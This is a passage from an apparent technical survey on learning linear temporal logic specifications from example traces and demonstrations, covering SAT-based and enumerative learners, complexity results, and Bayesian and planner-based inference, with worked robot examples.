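Without the demand for a small formula, the task is trivial. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, describe a formula that always works. For each pair of an acceptable and an unacceptable trace, find the first step at which they differ and write down what sets the acceptable trace apart there. Then join the pieces with "and" and "or". For the four runs this gives

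green or (not blue and X green).

The formula classifies all four runs correctly, but it depends only on the first two steps. It rejects a run in which the robot crosses open floor for two steps and reaches green on the third, although that run obeys the rule. With more data, the same method produces a longer list of differences and still no general rule. Neider and Gavran also prefer small formulas because people find them easier to read.

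### Which formulas are smallest

No formula of size 1 or 2 separates the two acceptable runs from the two unacceptable ones. A formula of size 1 depends only on step 0, and one acceptable run and one unacceptable run both start on open floor. A formula of size 2 puts F, G or X in front of a proposition or its negation. With F or G, its truth depends only on which sets of propositions occur in the run, and all four runs contain the same three sets. With X, it depends only on step 1, where an acceptable run and an unacceptable run are both in green.

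Three formulas of size 3 do separate the runs. (F G blue does too, but on finite traces it means the same as G F blue.)

| Trace | Label | not blue U green | X X blue | G F blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅, {green}, {blue} | acceptable | true | true | true |
| {green}, ∅, {blue} | acceptable | true | true | true |
| ∅, {blue}, {green} | unacceptable | false | false | false |
| {blue}, {green}, ∅ | unacceptable | false | false | false |
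| {green}, {blue}, ∅ (added later) | acceptable | true | false | false |

X X blue means that the robot is in blue at the third step, and G F blue means that the run ends in blue. Both patterns are coincidences in these recordings. Adding a fifth trace, in which the robot visits green, then blue, and finishes on open floor, rules out both formulas and leaves the intended one.

The result also depends on how formula size is counted. Neider and Gavran count "not" as a separate symbol, so "not blue U green" has size 4. On the original four traces, the two accidental formulas would then be the smallest. When several formulas tie, their learner returns the first one it finds, though a user can request others.

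The formula F(green and F blue), of size 5, also separates the five traces, but it describes an errand (visit green, then blue) rather than a ban (no blue before green). The learner selects the ban only because it is shorter. If the unacceptable trace ∅, {green}, {red} is added, the intended formula becomes G(not red) and (not blue U green), of size 6. The errand formula still separates the traces and is now the shorter of the two, so the learner selects it instead. Adding an acceptable run that never visits blue, such as ∅, {green}, ∅, rules out the errand formula.

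Choosing the smallest formula that fits the data can give the wrong formula. A learner can look for informative traces itself. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) does this by searching for traces that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects. Without any unacceptable traces, the formula "true" would always be a smallest formula that fits, so learning from demonstrations alone needs a criterion other than size.

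An accidental formula can even do well on new data. Camacho and McIlraith simulated four agents, each of which shipped five orders in its own fixed sequence, and learned formulas to tell each agent from the others. Most of the formulas had size 3. One of them, "order 5 is not shipped until a certain stack is available", got a perfect score without describing the agent's shipping sequence. Such a formula is good enough for recognising which of the four known agents is acting, but as a constraint on a new agent it would permit many sequences that the original agent never used.

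### Handing the search to a SAT solver

Neider and Gavran find a smallest formula with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that meet a list of conditions, or reports that there are none. For a given size n, their method works as follows:

1. Number the symbols of the unknown formula from 1 to n, so that every operator has a higher number than its operands. Symbol n is then the outermost operator.
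2. Introduce variables for the shape of the formula, such as "symbol 3 is U" and "the left operand of symbol 3 is symbol 1". Conditions on these variables ensure that they describe exactly one formula.
3. Introduce a variable for the truth value of each symbol at each step of each trace. Further conditions copy the definitions of the operators. For example, if symbol 2 is X and its operand is symbol 1, then symbol 2 is true at step t exactly if symbol 1 is true at step t + 1.
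4. Require symbol n to be true at step 0 of every acceptable trace and false at step 0 of every unacceptable one.
5. Run the solver. If it finds a solution, read the formula off the variables from step 2. If there is none, increase n by one and start again.

The first formula this produces is as small as possible, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size. On the robot's original four runs, counting "not blue" as one symbol, the solver finds no formula for n = 1 or n = 2. For n = 3 there are 36 truth-value variables, three for each of the 12 steps in the four traces. The table shows their values in one solution, with one digit per step (1 for true, 0 for false).

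| Symbol | ∅, {green}, {blue} | {green}, ∅, {blue} | ∅, {blue}, {green} | {blue}, {green}, ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: not blue | 110 | 110 | 101 | 011 |
| 2: green | 010 | 100 | 001 | 010 |
| 3: U, with operands 1 and 2 | 110 | 100 | 001 | 010 |

The first digits in the bottom row are 1, 1, 0 and 0, as the labels require.

Neider and Gavran developed the method for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop. The truth values repeat with the loop, so a finite number of variables is enough. Camacho and McIlraith built a version for finite traces, in which the solver constructs an automaton with a state for each part of the formula. For an acceptable trace, the solver has to find one accepting run of this automaton. For an unacceptable trace, it would have to show that every run fails, and there can be exponentially many. Camacho and McIlraith avoid this by requiring an accepting run for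 the negated formula, obtained by swapping "and" with "or", strong next with weak next, and so on.

The number of conditions grows quickly with the data. In tests on 192 data sets generated from common LTL patterns, Neider and Gavran's solver often ran out of time once the traces totaled more than about 2,000 steps, for example 200 traces of ten steps each. Camacho and McIlraith found that the effort rose markedly for formulas of more than eight symbols.

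Neider and Gavran therefore offer a faster variant that does not guarantee a smallest formula. It runs the solver on small subsets of the traces, then builds a decision tree that uses the resulting formulas as tests. With the default settings, this variant finished all 192 data sets, taking 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as those of the exact method, although about 70 per cent were the same size.

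### Building formulas from the bottom up

A learner can also try formulas in order of size instead of using a solver. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) starts from an enumerator of this kind, which an earlier group developed for graphics processors. The enumerator begins with the atomic propositions and builds each larger formula by applying an operator to formulas it already has.

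The enumerator stores a row of digits for each formula, as in the table above, and computes new rows from old ones with a few fast operations. For example, applying X shifts the digits for each trace one place to the left and puts a 0 at the end. On the first trace, "not blue" has the digits 110, so X(not blue) has 100.

If two formulas have the same digits on every trace, the enumerator keeps only one of them, because swapping one for the other inside a larger formula would not change the larger formula's digits on these data. None of the four original runs enters red, so "red", "X red" and "F red" have only zeros as digits, and the enumerator keeps only one of the three.

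Even so, the number of formulas soon becomes unmanageable. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) note in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* that, in a language with two propositions and the operators X, F, G, "and" and "or", each additional symbol multiplies the number of formulas by about seven. This language has 119,118 formulas of size 8 and roughly 40 billion of size 15.

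### Combining small formulas

Many specifications are long only because they join several short rules. Bathie and colleagues use this fact in their tool Bolt, which enumerates formulas up to size 8. If none separates the traces, Bolt stops applying temporal operators and joins the formulas it has with "and" and "or".

Once Bolt uses only "and" and "or", only the digit for step 0 matters. On the four original runs, X X blue has the digits 100, 100, 000, 000, and G F blue has 111, 111, 000, 000. The enumerator has to keep both formulas, because putting another X in front of them would give different results at step 0. At this later stage, Bolt can drop one because their step 0 digits match. In a sample of 780 tasks, dropping such duplicates reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average.

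The remaining problem is called Boolean set cover. Each formula stands for the set of traces that satisfy it, and the learner has to combine these sets so that the result contains every acceptable trace and no unacceptable one. With all the additions, the robot's data contains four acceptable and three unacceptable traces. "Not blue U green" accepts the four acceptable traces and rejects the two on which blue comes first, but it wrongly accepts the trace ∅, {green}, {red}. G(not red) also accepts the four acceptable traces, and it rejects the trace with red. Joining the two formulas with "and" labels all seven traces correctly.

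This formula is small enough to find by enumeration alone. For larger ones, Bolt keeps only the 100 formulas of each size that label the most traces correctly. It also discards a formula if it finds another of the same size or smaller that is right on all the same traces. If the search fails, Bolt splits the larger of the two sets of traces in half and solves each half separately. It joins the results with "or" if it split the acceptable traces and with "and" if it split the unacceptable ones. This always produces a separating formula as long as, for every pair of an acceptable and an unacceptable trace, some formula in the collection accepts the acceptable trace and rejects the other. The result may not be the smallest separating formula.

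The idea of using set cover came from an earlier tool, Scarlet, which Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*. Scarlet enumerates formulas that describe events in a fixed order, such as "an office, and later a container", and then combines them. It usually outputs a formula early and replaces it with smaller ones as time allows. Its language has no "until". Without that operator, the smallest formulas that separate the robot's five traces in the first table have five symbols, and one of them is the errand F(green and F blue). The designer's choice of operators can therefore determine whether the learner returns a ban or an errand.

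### Speed and formula size

Bathie and colleagues compared the two tools on 15,595 tasks, with traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps and up to 100 traces of each kind. Each tool had 60 seconds per task.

| | Bolt | Scarlet |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 14,374 (92%) | 11,468 (74%) |
| Average time on solved tasks | 2.05 s | 4.21 s |
| Average size, relative to the shortest formula any tool found | 1.01 | 1.15 |

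Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70 per cent of the tasks. The averages are closer because they include the hard tasks that only Bolt solved. According to Bathie and colleagues, Scarlet cannot reliably learn formulas longer than 15 symbols. It did better than Bolt when the formula required several events in any order, solving 1,304 of 1,800 tasks against Bolt's 1,082. The hardest tasks for Scarlet had one acceptable trace and many unacceptable ones that differed from it in only a few places. Scarlet solved 3 of these 500 tasks, and Bolt solved 304.

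The GPU version of the enumerator could handle 11,038 of the tasks. It solved 10,948 of them, and Bolt solved 10,259. The GPU version can't process traces of 64 steps or more.

These results come from favourable conditions. For most tasks, a known formula generated the labels, so those labels contain no errors. Over half the tasks are from one family, random conjunctions, on which both tools do well. The scores measure only whether a tool's formula fitted the data and how short it was, not whether the tool recovered the formula behind the labels.

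The traces are also short compared with the 1,000 steps of a run in ZoneEnv. A designer can shorten a trace by deleting consecutive repeats, so that 200 steps on open floor become one. This doesn't change the truth of any formula without X, so it is harmless for the blue requirement, but it would remove the timing information needed to learn a deadline.

### Limiting the shape of the formula

Often the user knows something about the rule that the traces don't show. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, give the example of a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. On an acceptable run the robot starts in A and then stays in B. On an unacceptable run it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. A learner may return "A and X G B", which requires the robot to repeat the acceptable run exactly. A learner that returns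 the smallest formula does no better, since "A", which only requires the robot to start in A, separates the two runs.

Their tool, ATLAS, lets the user restrict the formula, for example by requiring that it mention R or that it have the form G φ with no temporal operator in φ. Under the second restriction, the smallest formula that separates these two runs is G(not R). Users can also state preferences, such as using certain propositions as often as possible. ATLAS translates all this into a MaxSAT problem, a variant of SAT in which some conditions must hold and the solver satisfies as many of the others as it can.

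In another example, two processes share a resource and must never use it at the same time. Given a recorded run, an ordinary learner may return "process 0 is at its first instruction", which is true at the start of every run, so adding more acceptable runs would not rule it out. If the user asks for a formula of the form G φ, where φ has no temporal operators and mentions the shared resource as much as possible, ATLAS finds "always, the two processes are not both using the resource".

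Simpler tools accept a template with gaps. They offer less control, because the learner can fill the gap φ in G φ with another temporal formula, and may choose "F(process 0 is at its first instruction)". More specialised learners have a fixed form built in. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) describes how to learn formulas made up of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system, much like the contracts for tool-using agents.

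Restricting the form of the formula can reduce the number of traces needed. If the designer of the zone robot had asked for a formula whose outermost operator is U, the original four traces would have been enough to identify "not blue U green" as the smallest one that separates them. But a restriction can also rule out every solution. No formula G φ with a propositional φ separates those four traces, though the designer can at least infer from this that the rule depends on order.

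### Why learning is hard in the worst case

To study how hard the problem is, theorists ask whether a given set of traces has a separating formula of size at most a given number k. This question is in the class NP, so a computer can check a proposed formula quickly. For most versions of the language, the question is also NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in NP. In those cases, no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time for all inputs unless P = NP.

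Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, classified every language that uses some selection of X, F, G, "and" and "or", without negation or "until". With a fixed list of propositions, the problem is NP-complete if the language contains any of these pairs:

- X and "and"
- X and "or"
- F and "and"
- G and "or"

Of the 32 possible selections, 19 are hard and 13 take polynomial time, but those 13 can express very little. The hard ones are already hard with two or three propositions.

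Fijalkow and Lagarde's proof for X and "and" shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses the set cover problem, which is known to be NP-complete: given a collection of sets, choose as few as possible that together contain every element. Suppose the robot has one acceptable run of five steps, on which it is never in blue, and five unacceptable runs:

- run 1 is in blue at steps 0 and 3;
- run 2 is in blue at steps 0 and 1;
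- run 3 is in blue at steps 1, 2 and 3;
- run 4 is in blue at step 2;
- run 5 is in blue at step 4 only.

A formula built from "blue", "not blue", X and "and" can only state what holds at particular steps. Since it must be true of the acceptable run, all it can say is "not blue" at certain steps. It has to check step 4 to reject run 5. To reject the others it needs a selection of steps at which each of them is in blue at least once. Steps 0 and 2 suffice, and no single step does. The smallest formula is therefore

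not blue and X X (not blue and X X not blue),

which has nine symbols. Reaching step 4 costs the same whatever else the formula checks, and each additional check costs two more symbols, so a smallest formula checks as few steps as possible. Each step acts as a set, containing the runs that are in blue at that step. Any set cover problem can take this form, and a fast learner would therefore be a fast solver for set cover.

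If the language also contained G, then G(not blue) would separate these runs with two symbols. A hardness proof for a small language thus doesn't necessarily carry over to a larger one, and Mascle and colleagues needed other traces for the richer languages. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) gives a proof for LTL with "until" that turns any SAT problem into a learning problem, the reverse of what Neider and Gavran's learner does. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024), by the same three researchers, shows that the problem becomes easy if one fixes in advance how many two-place operators, such as "and" and "until", the formula may contain.

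### What hardness means in practice

These results concern the smallest formula, since Neider and Gavran's recipe of listing differences already produces some separating formula in polynomial time. For formulas that use only X and "and", Mascle and colleagues gave a fast algorithm that stays within a factor of three of the smallest size, correcting Fijalkow and Lagarde's claim that no fast algorithm could guarantee a constant factor. This is possible because a formula that looks as far as the m-th step needs at least m symbols, while checking every step up to that point takes only 3m − 2. For formulas that use only F and "and", Mascle and colleagues proved that if the list of propositions can grow with the data, no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant factor unless P = NP.

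Worst-case results also don't show how long a typical problem takes. For the five operators that Mascle and colleagues studied, plain enumeration takes time proportional to the number and length of the traces, but exponential in the size of the formula. With three propositions, one more symbol in the formula can multiply the time by as much as 32. But a single safety rule is usually short. Most of the formulas in the table of common requirements have fewer than eight symbols, and learning one such rule from thousands of traces is feasible.

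A complete rulebook can be far too long to find by enumeration. For example, ten precedence rules of three symbols each, joined by nine "and"s, make a formula of 39 symbols. Set cover suits this case because each rule is short and only the combination is long. On the benchmark family of random conjunctions, Bolt solved 8,074 of 8,172 tasks. Set cover helps less with a long formula that doesn't break up into short parts, such as a chain of events in which each depends on the one before.

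## Inferring a formula from demonstrations alone

Demonstrations are recorded runs of an expert that the learner takes to be acceptable. They are usually easier to collect than unacceptable runs, since few people would drive a robot through red zones just to record it. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out that bad examples are also hard to get for medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting one could mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian.

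Suppose an expert steers the robot three times:

- ∅, {green}, {blue}
- {green}, {blue}, ∅
- ∅, {green}, ∅

The formula "true", which allows every run, fits these demonstrations. A formula that allows only these three runs also fits, and so does the intended formula, G(not red) and (not blue U green). Because there are no unacceptable runs to rule out formulas that allow too much, the learner needs another criterion for choosing a formula that forbids what it should.

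### The strictest formula of a given size

Roy and colleagues' learner must find a formula of at most n symbols that is true of every demonstration, such that no stricter formula within the size limit is also true of them all. One formula is stricter than another if the runs it allows are a proper subset of the runs the other allows. The strictness requirement rules out the formula "true", which allows every run, and the size limit is meant to prevent a formula that merely lists the demonstrations.

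The result depends heavily on n. For the three demonstrations above, counting "not blue" as one symbol:

- If n = 2, F green is a valid answer, and so is G(not red). Neither is stricter than the other, and the learner returns only one of them.
- If n = 3, "not blue U green" also fits. It is stricter than F green, which is therefore no longer a valid answer.
- If n = 7, the formula (not blue U green) and X X(not green) fits and is stricter still. It bans green at the third step, merely because no demonstration was in green at that moment.

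Nothing in the demonstrations indicates which limit is right.

To find a strict formula, the learner generates its own unacceptable runs. It starts with "true" as its current formula, and a solver proposes another formula that fits the demonstrations. If the proposal is stricter, it becomes the current formula. Otherwise the learner looks for a run that the proposal allows and the current formula forbids, and adds it to a list of unacceptable examples. This rules out the proposal but no formula stricter than the current one, because all of those forbid the run too.

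Two formulas may differ only on extremely long runs. To guarantee the strictest answer, one of the algorithms has to consider runs of up to 2^(2^(n+1)) steps, a number with 617 digits when n = 10. In their experiments, Roy and colleagues considered only 8 steps and gave up the guarantee.

They tested the method on 12 common LTL patterns, with 10,000 acceptable ten-step runs for each. The learned formula was at least as strict as the original in five cases, compared with three for a slower algorithm that relies entirely on made-up examples. In every other case, the learned formula allowed some run that the original forbade, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety constraint.

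In simulated drone flights, the method also found that the drone either always glides or never glides, and that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. Both formulas describe how this drone flew, but they aren't necessarily rules that a drone should follow.

More demonstrations cannot remove the ambiguity completely, as E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Suppose a learner receives acceptable runs one at a time and may revise its formula after each. For any finite set of runs, some LTLf formula allows exactly those runs, so a successful learner must eventually settle on that formula if it keeps seeing only those runs. If the true rule allows every run, a teacher can repeat a few runs until the learner settles, add a new run, wait until it settles again, and so on. The learner then keeps changing its formula and never settles on "true".

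### Tight numbers

TeLEx, a tool that Susmit Jha and colleagues described in 2019, applies the idea of tightness to signal temporal logic. The user supplies a formula with the numbers left blank, such as c in G(d_red > c), where d_red is the robot's distance from red. TeLEx then looks for values for which the demonstrations barely satisfy the formula.

TeLEx favours a robustness that is positive but small. If the robot's closest distance to red was 0.25, the robustness of G(d_red > c) is 0.25 − c, so TeLEx puts c just below 0.25. Maximising robustness would not work here, because it grows without limit as c falls, and the resulting formula would forbid nothing.

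If the real limit is 0.2, this formula is slightly too strict, which is usually harmless. But if a cautious expert always stays a metre away from red, a tight formula requires every later robot to do the same, and a robot may then be unable to pass through a safe gap.

### Comparison with a random agent

Kasenberg and Scheutz compare the demonstrator with an agent that chooses its actions at random. The demonstrator should obey a good formula much better than the random agent does. The formula "True" fails this test because both agents obey it equally well.

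The comparison uses violation cost, the discounted number of steps that a run would have to skip to satisfy the formula. A formula's score is the demonstrator's violation cost minus the random agent's, so lower scores are better. The search looks for formulas with low scores and few symbols. It returns every formula for which it found no alternative at least as good on both measures and better on one, and the designer chooses among them.

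Kasenberg and Scheutz tried two ways of calculating the demonstrator's violation cost. The first scores outcomes, using the states the demonstrator reached. Recorded runs are finite and the formulas apply to infinite ones, so this method assumes that the demonstrator acts at random after the recording ends. The second scores actions, using the expected violation cost of an agent that always chooses among the actions the demonstrator chose in the same situation. To calculate this, the learner has to know the environment's transition probabilities.

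To show the difference, they built an environment with one good state and one bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1 per cent of the time and otherwise to the bad state. The action "notry" always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator wants to satisfy "G good" and therefore always tries. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, it reached the good state once.

Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for formulas of the form G φ using genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters candidates. They ran the search 20 times with each score. Scoring by outcomes put "G good" among the best formulas in only 2 runs. In the other 18, the search returned "G false", which no behaviour can satisfy and which had the same score. Scoring by actions put "G good" among the best formulas in all 20 runs. Scoring by actions works better because an agent that always tries reaches the good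 state on 1 per cent of its steps, compared with 0.5 per cent for a random agent, which tries only half the time. This difference doesn't depend on how lucky the demonstrator was in three short recordings.

Even with scoring by actions, "G good" did not have the best score. "G(good or X good)" scored better in some runs, and "G good" stayed on the list because it is shorter.

The second environment is a dirty room with a vacuum robot that has to recharge. The demonstrator's formula was

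G((X vacuum) U roomClean),

which requires the robot's next action to be vacuuming, again and again, until the room is clean. The search never recovered this formula as one of the best. It did generate it as a candidate, but "G F roomClean" has three symbols instead of five and scored slightly better. "G F roomClean" and "G roomClean" were among the best formulas in all 20 runs, with both ways of scoring.

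Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these formulas, especially "G roomClean", describe the behaviour better than the original does, since they are shorter and lead to the same runs. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to imitate the robot in this room, but weaker if the formula is to constrain other agents. Neither formula includes vacuuming, so a robot could satisfy both by letting someone else do it.

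With scoring by actions, the search took an average of about nine hours and nine minutes in this environment, which has only 77 states and five actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the method intractable for much larger problems. The experiments show that it can work, but they concede that a simple reward would have been enough in both environments and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably have found it faster.

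### Formulas compared with learned rewards

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) then made a direct comparison in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, looking for a task that inverse reinforcement learning cannot handle. A robot looks after a patient who occasionally signals that care is welcome or unwelcome. The robot should give care if and only if the last signal was that care is welcome. At each step, the state shows any new signal and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, but not what the patient currently wants.

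In each of 500 trials, the demonstrator followed the correct formula for 30 runs of 30 steps. Inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward from these runs, and a robot then acted on that reward. In every trial, the robot did the wrong thing on 30 to 70 per cent of its steps.

Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory, since the right action depends on a signal that may have come much earlier. But the state already records the robot's previous action, which is enough memory for this task. The robot can follow every new signal and otherwise repeat its previous action. This policy satisfies the formula, and the robot would learn it if rewarded for each correct action.

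Inverse reinforcement learning could not find such a reward because, in this experiment, the reward depended only on the state. The robot's actions don't affect the patient's signals, so the chances of reaching each next state depend only on whether the robot gives care now. With this kind of reward, the same action is best in every state. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time, as the robots in the experiment were. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about memory. Arnold and colleagues' three-state example illustrates the point about memory better, because there the state really doesn't record where the agent came from.

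The experiment also tested only one of the two methods. Kasenberg and colleagues write that formula inference could find the care formula in principle, but they do not report trying it. They expect it would take a long time because the formula is complex. The formula has 15 symbols, three times as many as the cleaning formula that the earlier search failed to recover.

One experiment ran formula inference on demonstrators that had no formula. In each of 50 trials, the demonstrator maximised its total reward on a grid of 16 cells, each with a random reward. Agents that followed the inferred formulas often earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. An inferred formula can thus be useful for predicting behaviour even when the demonstrator was not following it, so a good fit does not prove that the demonstrator recognised the formula as a limit.

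If the formulas are already known, demonstrations can show how much each one matters. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) infer the weights that a demonstrator gives to conflicting norms. Weights are numbers, so the learner can improve them in small steps instead of searching through formulas.

### A prior over formulas

Bayesian inference replaces the search for one best formula with a probability for each formula. It combines a prior, which is the formula's probability before the learner sees any data, with a likelihood, which measures how well the formula explains the demonstrations:

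P(φ | demonstrations) ∝ P(φ) × P(demonstrations | φ).

Shah, Kamath and colleagues applied this to LTL in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018). To keep the number of formulas manageable, they consider only those that join three kinds of rule with "and":

- something always holds, such as G(not red);
- a subtask eventually gets done, such as F green;
- one subtask must not happen before another, such as "not blue U green".

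The last two kinds can also depend on a condition, for example that a green zone is accessible. The designer must supply the atomic propositions and the list of possible subtasks, and the learner then infers which rules of each kind apply. A response rule such as "after every visit to blue, go to green" has a different form, so the method cannot find it no matter how many demonstrations it receives.

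The prior also describes which orderings are plausible. One version assumes all subtasks form a single sequence. Another allows several separate sequences, with no required order between them. A third arranges the subtasks in trees, where each subtask has to come before everything below it.

The method uses the likelihood to make up for the missing bad examples. If a formula consists of N rules, there are 2ᴺ combinations of rules kept and rules broken, and only one of them satisfies the whole formula. Shah and colleagues treat all the combinations as equally likely for a run generated without regard to the rules. Such a run is less likely to satisfy a formula with more rules, so they make the likelihood of a satisfied formula proportional to 2ᴺ. Each extra rule that a demonstration satisfies therefore doubles the formula's odds. Ten such demonstrations multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which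 can outweigh a prior that favours shorter formulas.

This has much the same effect as looking for the strictest formula, but it tolerates mistakes, because a demonstration that breaks a formula lowers that formula's probability without reducing it to zero. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that assigns the same value to every satisfied formula. It favoured simple formulas that rule out little, as expected without negative examples.

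They measured success by dividing the number of rules that the inferred and true formulas share by the number that appear in either. In one simulated world, an agent had to avoid threats and visit five places, three of them in a fixed order. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both priors they tested. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. An existing method, TempLogIn, found none of the required behaviour with three-clause formulas. With five clauses, it did not finish within 24 hours, even though it was also given unacceptable runs to learn from.

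Shah and colleagues also recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. The demonstrators had to place up to eight pieces, keep their wrists clear of a centrepiece, and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. The prior with separate sequences put the true formula among the five most probable in every test. With the tree-based prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula included an extra rule that the fork had to be placed before the spoon, which only four demonstrations broke.

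The true formula has 12 rules: one for the centrepiece, eight for placing the pieces, and three for the order of the two plates and the bowl, one for each pair. An inferred formula with all 12 and one extra has a similarity of 12/13, or 92 per cent. Shah and colleagues report similarities above 90 per cent as a success, and they note that extra orderings do not lead to incorrect behaviour, which is true when a robot sets the table by itself. But a monitor that used this formula would reject four of the 71 acceptable demonstrations, because the extra rule reflects a habit that most participants happened to share.

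*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version of the method that can also use unacceptable runs when they are available. In this model, an unacceptable run mainly counts against formulas that would allow it. It does little to distinguish between long formulas, because all but one of the 2ᴺ combinations of kept and broken rules violate a formula with N rules.

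### A planner that predicts the demonstrator

Shah and colleagues' likelihood does not account for the environment. If the only road to the destination passes through green, every demonstration will satisfy F green, and this will count as evidence for the formula even though the demonstrator could not avoid green. A planner can correct this by estimating how an agent trying to satisfy a given formula would behave in that environment.

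The planners in this line of work follow the principle of maximum entropy. Among all policies that satisfy the formula with a given probability, they choose the most random one. In the simplest case, an agent chooses once among several plans, and the probability of each plan is proportional to e^λ if it satisfies the formula and to 1 if it doesn't. The number λ measures how reliably the demonstrator achieves its aims. The surprise of a demonstration is the negative logarithm of its probability.

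Suppose the robot has a destination behind a blue zone and can choose between four plans:

- drive straight through blue to the destination;
- go to green, then through blue to the destination;
- enter blue, turn back to green, then go through blue to the destination;
- stay where it is.

The demonstrator goes to green first. With λ = 3, a plan that satisfies the formula has a weight of about 20.1. The table scores four formulas by adding each formula's size to the total surprise of the demonstrations, and a lower score is better.

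| Formula | Size | Probability of the demonstrated plan | Surprise | Total, 1 demonstration | Total, 5 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F destination | 2 | 0.33 | 1.12 | 3.12 | 7.58 |
| F destination and F green | 5 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 5.74 | 8.71 |
| F destination and (not blue U green) | 6 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 6.14 | 6.70 |
| F destination and G(not blue) | 5 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 6.39 | 11.93 |

After one demonstration, the detour could easily be chance, and the shortest formula has the lowest total. After five, the ban on blue before green is the best explanation of the four. If the comparison left out the plan that enters blue and then turns back, which the demonstrator never chose, the errand F green would explain the detour exactly as well as the ban does, with one symbol fewer.

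An early method by Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, from 2017, sped up the search by ordering formulas from stricter to looser. Kasenberg and colleagues note that it covers only formulas that can be decided within a bounded number of steps. Roy and colleagues add that the ordering has to be computed in advance, which makes the method hard to extend to all of LTL.

### Turning surprise into labelled examples

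*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for such an arrangement. Its method, DISS, uses a planner to guess whether runs that nobody demonstrated are acceptable. It can then pass these labelled runs to an ordinary learner that needs both acceptable and unacceptable examples.

The example is a grid of 64 cells, some of which contain lava, water, drying or recharging cells. At each step, wind pushes the agent down with a probability of 1/32. In one demonstration, the agent slips into the water, goes out of its way to a drying cell, and only then heads for a recharging cell. The true rule is that the agent must avoid lava, reach a recharging cell, and dry off before recharging if it has touched water.

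DISS repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a small automaton that agrees with all the labels guessed so far. At the start there are none.
2. Use the planner to find the point at which changing the value of the alternatives would do most to reduce the surprise of the demonstrations.
3. Choose a run that departs from the demonstration there, and reverse its label. If the agent passed up a direct route to a recharging cell, the route may have been unacceptable. If an unfinished demonstration seems to be heading somewhere, finishing it that way may be acceptable.
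4. Draw a new automaton that agrees with the new label too. Compare the candidates by size plus surprise, usually keep the better one, and occasionally accept a worse one so that the search doesn't get stuck.

Suppose the current automaton requires only that the agent avoid lava and recharge. The detour to the drying cell is then surprising, because the agent could have gone straight from the water to a recharging cell. DISS labels the direct route unacceptable, so the next automaton must reject that route.

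Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first tested DISS with a learner that already had the rules about lava and recharging and saw one unfinished demonstration. DISS found a probable automaton within six attempts. In a second test, the learner started with no rules and saw two complete demonstrations. In both tests, it learned that the agent has to dry off after touching water. In the second, it also learned to avoid lava, although the agent never entered lava in either demonstration.

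DISS took 353 seconds in the first test and 542 in the second. A program that tried automata in order of size took 820 and 617 seconds, and the automata it found were less probable. These tests used one small map and four colours. Ignoring blank cells and treating several steps on the same colour as one also made the learning task easier.

One or two demonstrations can be enough because each contains many decisions. A detour of several steps is much more surprising than a single odd choice, if the planner has an accurate model of the map and the wind. DISS also doesn't assume that every demonstration succeeded, which matters when the wind can make an expert fail.

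The learned automata differed from the true one mainly in how they treated runs that continue after the agent reaches a recharging cell. On this map, with a planning horizon of 15 steps, many of these differences had no effect on behaviour, so the demonstrations could not reveal them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. If two rules lead to nearly the same behaviour on a map, no learner can tell them apart there without other information. For example, a learner cannot discover that red is forbidden from demonstrations on a map with no red zones.

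DISS can also go wrong when two actions have the same effect. If the demonstrator took one, the learner may treat the other as an alternative that the demonstrator rejected, and may then label the demonstration unacceptable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating all actions as equivalent until the search finds a formula under which their values differ.

### Learning inside a hand-written limit

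The designer often knows the most important prohibitions and needs demonstrations only for the rest of the task. In *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints* (2021), Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues let the designer write a safety formula by hand. Every run that violates it serves as an unacceptable example, so a single formula such as G(not red) supplies infinitely many.

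One example is an underwater robot that must explore a shipwreck and observe a school of fish while avoiding coral reefs. Operators demonstrate the mission, and the designer writes the rule about the reefs. The learner produces an automaton with probabilities on its transitions, which show how often the operators preferred each option. A planner can then choose the most preferred run that a given robot can carry out in a given environment.

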